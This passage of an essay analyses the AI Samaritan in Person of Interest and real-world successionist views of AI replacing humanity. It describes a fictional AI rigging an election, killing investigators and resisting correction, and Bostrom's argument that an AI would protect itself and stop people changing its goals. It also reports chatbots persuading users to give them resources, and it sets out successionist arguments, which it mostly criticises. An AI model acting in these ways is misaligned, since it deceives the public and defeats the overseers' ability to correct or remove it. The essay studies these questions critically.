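Greer has two better replies. The first is that Mill accepted temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, and the Great Filter might be such an emergency. But Mill had in mind free nations that chose a dictator for a limited time, to remove whatever was keeping them from freedom. Greer tricked his country into accepting Samaritan, and he never mentions a date for it to step down.

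Greer could also use Mill's exception for countries that weren't "advanced in civilisation" by arguing that no country is advanced compared with Samaritan. Mill worked for the East India Company and defended British rule in India on similar grounds. Most readers now would reject that defense, and people who claimed to be more advanced have often benefited from the claim.

Mill added that even under a lenient despot, people would remain "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), builds a theory of freedom around this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard example, a group of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves have a good deal of it. Pettit thinks they are unfree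 because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

Pettit develops this by improving on two older views of freedom. According to Hobbes, you are unfree only when something stops you from doing what you want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. He thought freedom requires all your options, which he compared to doors, to be open, including the ones you don't intend to use. Pettit adds that open doors aren't enough if a doorkeeper can shut them at will.

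The contented residents of Maple were free by Hobbes's standard, but nobody in the country is free by Pettit's, not even the people whom Samaritan labels irrelevant and never bothers. Pettit also counts deceiving people about their options as a way of reducing their freedom, so in his view voters in a rigged election are worse off than slaves whose master could interfere but doesn't.

Greer might answer that the Machine is a doorkeeper too. It watches the same people and could do them enormous harm, however kind it is. Pettit's theory does count against Finch, because, as Rost summarizes it, a government avoids dominating its citizens only if they have "equally shared control" over it. Finch's restrictions keep the Machine from governing, but for years they also leave it under the control of one unelected man. Finch is in a better position than Greer because he tries to limit the Machine's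 power, but the public has no more say in his decisions than in Greer's.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

Suppose Samaritan ruled publicly, through laws and officials who openly followed its recommendations. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher explains why this could still be a problem. An "algocracy" is government organized around computer algorithms. Danaher is concerned with officials who adopt such systems one at a time because they work well, rather than with an AI that seizes power.

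Danaher distinguishes the worry that a system collects data in secret from the worry that nobody can understand its decisions. Ending the secrecy wouldn't help with the second problem. He argues that people must be able to take part in and understand the decisions that govern them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes this harder.

Danaher compares it to an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know the system saves room, but they can't find anything without it. That general explanation may be enough for a warehouse. He thinks citizens should also be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a government's decision, because a government can force them to comply.

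Keeping a person involved doesn't necessarily solve this. Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate about military drones, where some weapons need a human command to fire and others fire on their own unless a person overrides them. Neither arrangement helps much if the people involved, like Control's agents, know too little to question the target.

Danaher also offers some of the best arguments for Greer's position. Algorithms can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and they might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, although he warns that they can also copy human biases. He thinks we should weigh such benefits against the loss of understanding, and he doubts that simply resisting these systems is right. But he rejects judging a government by its results alone, since that could justify cruelty to a witness if it led to a more accurate decision. Samaritan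 had much the same justification for putting Shaw through thousands of simulations.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that Danaher oversimplifies. It argues that a system that is impossible to understand is illegitimate only when this leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations toward them. That argument could defend a public, well-behaved Samaritan, but not the one in the show, which uses people's ignorance to murder without being held accountable.

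### Intelligence and good aims

Greer makes a large assumption, that Samaritan wants what is good for people. He calls it wiser than we are, and we normally expect a wise person to have good aims as well as a quick mind. But Samaritan has shown only that it is good at getting what it wants.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) sets out the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate goals could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A superintelligence could devote all of that skill to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

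Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that such an intelligent mind would discover what is right and then want to do it. Hume thought beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, the mind's other desires could be strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might also be brilliant at planning but lack whatever ability lets people grasp moral truths.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which goals a superintelligence could have, so it doesn't show that Samaritan's are bad. Bostrom thinks we can sometimes predict an AI's goals if we know who designed it and what they wanted. Greer could point out that Arthur Claypool built Samaritan to protect people. But Claypool let it evolve through so many versions that we may learn little about its goals from his intentions.

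Bostrom's paper also counts against Greer's belief that a machine is free of the appetites that corrupt people. An AI that didn't value survival for its own sake would still usually have a reason to survive, so that it could keep working toward its goal. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. Samaritan therefore doesn't need greed or vanity to kill an honest investigator, and if its goals are slightly wrong, it has a reason to stop anyone from correcting them.

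Finch expresses a similar doubt in ".exe" when he tells Greer that they will never know whether Samaritan cares about human lives. Greer has just shown him Samaritan's good works, but an indifferent ruler that needed people's cooperation would do the same things as a caring one.

To predict how Samaritan will treat people once it has nothing to fear from them, we need to know something about what it wants. Greer could say that its feelings don't matter as long as it treats people well, just as nobody asks whether a bridge cares about the people crossing it. But engineers can test a bridge and expect it to behave the same way afterward, whereas Samaritan might treat people well only while it needs their approval.

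Samaritan's record can't settle whether a wiser machine would have the right to rule, because Samaritan produced so much of the evidence. Mark Watches argues that New York's "perfect" day can't be its own justification, since it happened only because Samaritan intervened in thousands of ways.

"Never" may be too strong, since people might one day learn to read an AI's motives from its inner workings. Rost notes that researchers can already identify individual features inside working AI models, though this doesn't explain the models' decisions.

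Finch can't be certain about the Machine either, but he has better evidence. He taught it and has watched it for years, and it lets him enter a password that he expects to destroy it. An ASI that only wanted power would have a strong reason to stop him, as Samaritan tries to do.

### The bargain in numbers

Greer might say that if nobody can be sure about Samaritan, people should weigh the likely benefits against the risk. An example with invented numbers shows that a little doubt is enough to change the answer.

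Suppose Samaritan rules for 50 years and saves 14,000 more lives a year than it takes, or 700,000 in total. Suppose also that there is some chance that Greer has misjudged it, that nobody will be able to remove it, and that the mistake will eventually kill 300 million people. Multiplying 300 million by that chance gives the expected number of deaths.

| Chance of misjudgment | Expected deaths | Compared with 700,000 lives saved |
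|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 400,000 better |
| 0.23% | About 700,000 | Roughly even |
| 1% | 3 million | 2.3 million worse |
| 5% | 15 million | 14.3 million worse |

The bargain fails if the chance of misjudgment is above about 0.23 percent, or 1 in 430, so Finch would have to be almost certain of Samaritan to accept. A guided tour by its most devoted follower could hardly make him that confident.

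The result depends heavily on whether the mistake is permanent. If people had a 50 percent chance of removing a bad Samaritan in time, they could accept twice the risk, or about 0.47 percent. In the show, Finch's team destroys Samaritan, but only after it has killed a great many people, and they need another ASI to do it.

The Great Filter could make an even bigger difference. Suppose Samaritan also removed a 1 percent chance of some other catastrophe that would kill 300 million people. That would save an average of another 3 million lives, and the bargain would then be worth accepting up to a risk of about 1.2 percent. If the catastrophe were likelier or deadlier, the balance could easily favor Greer. His claim about extinction therefore matters far more to his case than falling crime or punctual trains, but he supports it the least.

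The calculation leaves out most of what Estlund, Mill and Pettit care about. A stolen election doesn't count in it unless somebody dies. It also counts only net lives saved, so if Samaritan killed 10,000 people a year and saved 24,000 others, it would get the same score as a ruler that killed nobody and saved 14,000. Many people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save two others.

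It also treats Samaritan as either a success or a catastrophe, when it might be a mediocre tyrant. And if we make the possible loss large enough, even a tiny chance of it will rule out almost anything. Finch could have used the same reasoning to argue against building the Machine, earlier versions of which had tried to kill him. The numbers are more useful for showing what Greer has to prove than for deciding the question.

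### Is another ASI inevitable?

Greer's remaining argument is that refusing Samaritan is pointless because another ASI will arise. The Machine's simulation of a world where it was never built supports him less than it seems to. Officials shut down Claypool's project largely because the Machine worked, so they would probably have kept funding Claypool if Finch had never built it. The simulation suggests that the government badly wanted such a system after the September 11 attacks, but it doesn't show that anyone would build another after seeing what Samaritan did.

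Many real-world experts expect very capable AI without necessarily thinking it inevitable. Rost cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047. Such estimates have been moving earlier, though Rost warns that they don't establish that anyone will build a superintelligence.

People are also trying to influence whether it happens. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action against uncontrolled development, and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that democracies should ask whether they want such powerful systems at all, and on what basis AI companies think they are authorized to build them.

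None of this proves that people could stop it. A moratorium would have to bind rival companies and governments, each of which might fear that another was cheating. Greer's prediction is plausible, but he isn't a neutral forecaster. He revived Samaritan after the government had abandoned it, and people who build something because they think it is inevitable make it more likely.

Even if Greer is right, it doesn't follow that people should keep Samaritan. A later superintelligence might be safer, especially if its builders learned from Samaritan. The public might also get to choose the terms on which it operates, a chance Greer denied them.

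Greer's stronger argument is that the world needs one ASI to guard against the next. Samaritan wrecked the competing project at Silverpool, and the Machine resisted Samaritan when no government could. But an ASI doesn't have to govern people to guard against another ASI. The Machine opposed Samaritan for more than a year without rigging an election or telling the public how to live.

This is still a serious objection to what Finch does next, because he expects his virus to destroy both ASIs. If another ASI appeared, people would have to face it without the Machine.

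## Is Greer a successionist, and who holds such views today?

Greer is a successionist only in a loose sense. He is glad to see Samaritan overtake humanity as the leading form of intelligence, but he expects people to go on living under its rule. Many successionists go further and argue that it could be good for AI to inherit the world even if people died out.

### Advising, ruling and replacing

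A superintelligent AI could advise people, who would remain free to ignore it. It could rule them, with decisions that bound even those who disagreed. Or it could replace them, so that the future belonged to AI whether or not any people were left.

Senator Garrison thinks he is getting an adviser, but Greer wants Samaritan to rule. Woodbury calls Samaritan an "enlightened despot", a role that requires human subjects, and Samaritan also needs the information that people generate.

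Greer also defends Samaritan by promising people more just government and a way to survive the Great Filter. He never explains why a world of machines would be good even with nobody around to benefit from it, as someone who wants AI to replace humanity would have to.

Greer's argument could still lead to successionism. He asks for Samaritan's commands without setting any conditions, and he accuses Finch of hobbling a superior mind. If Samaritan concluded that the world would run better without people, Greer could object only by saying that a lesser mind should overrule a greater one. Samaritan keeps people alive because they are a source of information, and that reason would disappear if it found another source.

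Greer seems to have accepted part of this already. His talk of an ark appears to mean that Samaritan will choose who survives, and he shows no concern for the people it leaves behind.

### Machines as our children

The roboticist Hans Moravec described an early and influential form of successionism in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He thought culture had begun to matter more than genes in human evolution, and that machines would soon be able to carry that culture forward without us. Truthdig's critical essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his claim that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" after four billion years of competing with one another. Moravec wasn't gloomy about this because he considered the machines our descendants. He also thought people might join them by having a robot surgeon copy their minds into a computer.

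AI succession differs from one generation giving way to the next, though comparing AIs to children makes it sound familiar. Parents usually know their children for decades before handing anything over, and they don't expect the children to use up the resources the parents need to live. Most people who want their children to inherit the world also mean human children.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that people would divide over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects with godlike abilities. His "Cosmists" see building them as almost a religious duty, even at the risk of human extinction, while his "Terrans" would fight to prevent it. De Garis sympathized with the Cosmists but feared that the war would kill billions. Greer talks about gods much as a Cosmist would, but he avoids a war by keeping Samaritan's existence secret from the people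 who would fight it.

Danaher takes a milder view in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, which argues that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because lives somewhat like ours would continue after we die. Danaher also worries about government by algorithms that nobody understands, so a person can evidently welcome artificial descendants without wanting to take orders from them. Greer is closer to the reverse, since he wants to take orders from an artificial intelligence and says little about descendants.

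### Shiller's argument from better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most careful case for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017). He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we could fairly easily leave out our worst traits. Evolution shaped people to survive, not to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly, but artificial creatures wouldn't have to.

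Shiller then argues from the common view that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. His example is climate change, where polluting for profit is wrong even though it changes who will be born, so that many of the people it harms would not otherwise have existed. He sees no good way to accept this while denying that we should greatly *benefit* future generations when doing so requires little sacrifice, even if that also changes who they are.

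Shiller argues that because land, energy and raw materials are limited, if the same resources could support artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, we should eventually use them for that and let humanity end. He calls this the "good and decent thing" for our species to do. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals.

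Under Shiller's proposal, humanity would shrink over several generations without anyone being killed, and the last people would have their artificial successors for company. Shiller says his argument doesn't justify forcing this on people who don't want it or stopping anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong to decline.

He considers the objection that human imperfections give life depth, because an achievement means little if we could never have failed. He replies that artificial creatures could have limits and obstacles too. This seems right, but it weakens the contrast between their lives and ours, since the limits he would have to give them may be hard to separate from some of the imperfections he wants to leave out.

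A bigger problem is that Shiller rules out force. If people remain free to have children, some will, and a single community that kept doing so would prevent extinction. Humanity would end only if everyone agreed or somebody overruled those who didn't, so his thesis describes something we might have reason to do but would probably never do.

Shiller's argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the new creatures would be conscious, which Shiller admits is controversial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their lives would be three times as good as ours if they were conscious and worth nothing if they weren't. With a 40 percent chance of consciousness, replacement would still be better on average, by 1.2 to 1, but the most likely result would be a world where nobody felt anything. Most people would refuse that bet, and they would have good reason to wait, since they could go ahead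 later if the evidence improved but could never undo human extinction.

### Sutton on inevitability

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), thinks succession will happen whether or not we want it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued for this in four steps:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
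2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last step of Sutton's argument is the most doubtful. Intelligence helps people get power, but the most intelligent people rarely run countries. His conclusion is also broader than replacement, because he allows that the successors might be augmented humans.

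Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming succession, since we could regret it even if it is inevitable. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building intelligence would be a triumph of that effort. He also sees it as one of four great stages of the universe, after dust formed stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He is also open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad".

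Patel accepted all four steps but not the optimism. He said a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before joining a revolution. He also didn't find it enough to regard AIs as our kin, since the Nazis were human. Sutton replied that people shouldn't feel entitled to control the whole future, but he agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That is hard to reconcile with his first argument, because consent doesn't mean much if the same thing will happen to those who refuse.

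Sutton has kept making his case. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create and would be an "unalloyed good". In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles in February, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. According to the host institute's abstract, he thinks we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

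The same talk warned against fear-based centralized control of people or AI and called for decentralized cooperation. Sutton and Greer are almost opposites on this. Greer frightens a government into giving one AI control over everybody, and Samaritan then destroys or hunts its rivals.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is trying to build a movement around the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. He has an interview series on the subject and in September 2025 held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the meeting.

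Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it now, like a torch, but AI might carry it much further and have experiences better than any we can imagine. If so, he asked, why not let it? He doesn't welcome every kind of AI takeover, and on a podcast in January, he and Wright (2026) discussed, among other things, which kinds to avoid.

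By Faggella's standard, an AI that was brilliant but felt nothing would be a poor successor, however well it governed. Greer has no such standard and never asks whether Samaritan is conscious. Both men have a low opinion of people as they are. Faggella has written that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth.

Others at the symposium disagreed about what should happen to humanity. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and expected only a select group to survive, which sounds much like Samaritan's ark. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if nobody survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

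Vox also describes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. He thinks the universe tends toward ever more intelligent systems and that we should speed this up, and he has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But a physical tendency isn't a reason to help it along, and people often work against such tendencies, as when they build railings to prevent falls.

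It is hard to tell how many people in AI think this way. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarizes an essay by David A. Price, who calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". Vox says the view isn't fringe and notes that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the symposium. But attending doesn't show agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. That suggests the group is small, although it could matter a great deal if its members build the most powerful AI.

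### Why the idea appeals, and what is wrong with it

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) asks why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points to the strain on people who want to think of themselves as good but build AI while knowing the arguments that it could be disastrous. They may also be sad that machines will surpass people at what people do best, and they have grown up believing technology makes life better. Successionism relieves all of this by letting them believe that their work is heroic, history is on their side and the future will be good.

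Greer fits the description of a successionist surprisingly well. He has bribed, kidnapped and murdered to bring Samaritan to power, and as he suffocates he assures Finch that history will revere them.

But a belief can be both comforting and true. In the LessWrong discussion of Kulveit's essay, one commenter warns that this kind of explanation easily turns into an attack on the people who hold the belief. The commenter notes that the economist Tyler Cowen has explained fear of AI in a similar way, as the pleasure of having secret, high-stakes knowledge. Kulveit answers that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help people predict or do anything, and almost no philosophers endorse the forms he describes. Shiller, a philosopher, endorses a form of it, and critics can examine his premises one at a time, so his argument at least deserves a reply on its merits.

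Kulveit gives some replies in an appendix. He accepts that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to AI, but he thinks people can become much wiser first, individually and together. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some future succession could be good, then acting as if they had shown that the likely one would be. He also warns against mistaking an AI's skill at persuasion for moral insight. Some chatbots have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for their rights, though these chatbots have not made much progress in philosophy.

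The first of these replies seems the strongest because critics can ask successionists why they are in a hurry without having to prove that human beings are better than every possible machine. Greer would answer that the Great Filter leaves no time, but Sutton and Shiller don't claim any such emergency.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects to judging humanity from the point of view of the universe. She says value is always value *to* someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to Faggella's cosmic questions but a weaker one to Shiller, whose artificial creatures would also be valuable to themselves. Samuel thinks Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* tells people to stay as they are, and she grants that this isn't enough, because human beings have always changed. She wants a new humanism for deciding which changes are worth making.

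Not every successionist wants to maximize something as abstract as intelligence or entropy. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, a LessWrong post that opposes successionism, points out that somebody might prefer a world where each human had been replaced by a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. This preference avoids some strange mathematics, but the people who would be replaced might still want a say in the decision.

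### Was Greer an "evil Singulatarian"?

After the season 3 finale in 2014, io9 described Greer as an "evil Singulatarian who believes that AI should rule us all". The word, usually spelled *Singularitarian*, refers to someone who expects a technological singularity, when superintelligent machines transform the world, and wants to help it go well.

"Singularitarian" is about half right as a description of Greer. He expects superintelligence to transform the world, and he works hard to bring it about. But Singularitarians needn't want AI to rule. Ray Kurzweil, probably the best known of them, hopes people will merge with their machines. MIRI, which now warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether a label that groups Singularitarianism with several other beliefs popular in Silicon Valley is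 too broad to tell us anything. "Singularitarian" also tells us little when it covers both Greer and the people who would most want to stop him.

io9 used the word "evil" for Greer, who stages a bombing, and not for everyone who looks forward to superintelligence. Shiller and Sutton both reject imposing succession on people. Faggella argues for succession in public, while Greer never makes a public case for Samaritan.

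The comparison with Greer still raises a fair question for successionists about consent. Kulveit argues that since most people want their children to inherit the future, the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. A company could also do it without either, by legally building a successor that nobody could later control. The people who built it would have acted voluntarily, but nobody else would have agreed to it. None of the successionists discussed here has a convincing plan for getting the consent of eight billion people.

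### How many people would accept rule by AI?

Replacing some politicians with AI might be popular, even though replacing humanity isn't. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about giving some of the seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favor. Support reached 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of people in Britain and 60 percent in the United States opposed it.

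These figures may overstate support for rule by AI. The question combined two proposals, and somebody fed up with politicians might have said yes mainly to have fewer of them. An AI with some of the seats could also be outvoted, unlike Samaritan. When the same university asked Europeans in 2019 about letting an AI make important decisions on running their country, about a quarter were in favor. The two surveys covered different sets of countries, but the wording probably explains part of the gap.

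Both surveys were also conducted before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when few people had talked with a capable AI, so they may be a poor guide to current opinion. Neither included a question about an AI that ruled in secret or that voters could never remove. Still, the results suggest that Greer could have found a sizable audience for his complaint about politicians if he had been willing to make it openly.

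### Albania's AI minister

Albania has put an AI in its cabinet, at least in name. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a virtual minister called Diella ("sun"). According to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, he promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". A week later, the avatar addressed parliament from a large screen. Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, quotes the speech's argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood".

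Rama's case for Diella is that people are corrupt, while a machine has no relatives to favor and no use for a bribe. This resembles the start of Greer's argument. Charter97 (2026) quotes a speech in which the avatar describes itself as having "no personal ambitions or interests". Albania had some reason to hope that technology would help. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that its electronic procurement system of the mid-2000s won praise for making government contracts more transparent. Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, reports that the online portal e-Albania carries 95 percent of public services.

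Diella never had a minister's power. It began as a chatbot on e-Albania. Kayser-Bril found in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that it still wasn't really part of the government two weeks after the announcement. A decree of September 19 made Rama responsible for it. In February 2026, Shehu reported that it was technically still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it could make decisions by itself.

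Diella does seem to do some good in that role. Alfapress' *New York Times*, an account of that newspaper's reporting, says that Diella helps people apply for services online, which has ended an old system of bribes for documents and appointments. Diella was next due to summarize bids for government contracts, and its work can be audited. Charter97 also cites a December 2025 analysis by the German Council on Foreign Relations, which credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with the other reports, which describe its work on tenders as still to come.

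In December 2025, a court put senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Even an incorruptible program offers little protection if the people who run it can decide what data it sees or keep a contract away from it altogether. The case might still seem to support Rama's low opinion of human officials, since the accusations are against people and not the software.

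Diella's face and voice belong to an actor, Anila Bisha, who is suing the government for €1 million in damages. She says she agreed to let e-Albania use them for a chatbot for one year, and learned they were being used for a minister when she watched Rama's presentation at home. The government says her claim has no basis.

Albanians at least know who is responsible for their AI minister. Bisha can name Rama in a lawsuit, and prosecutors can investigate the agency. Nobody in *Person of Interest* can sue or investigate Samaritan.

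ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation was still going on when Diella completed its first year. Rama defended Diella at the United Nations General Assembly on September 25, saying that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Those aims are more modest than making tenders incorruptible, and a chatbot that advises people could help with both.
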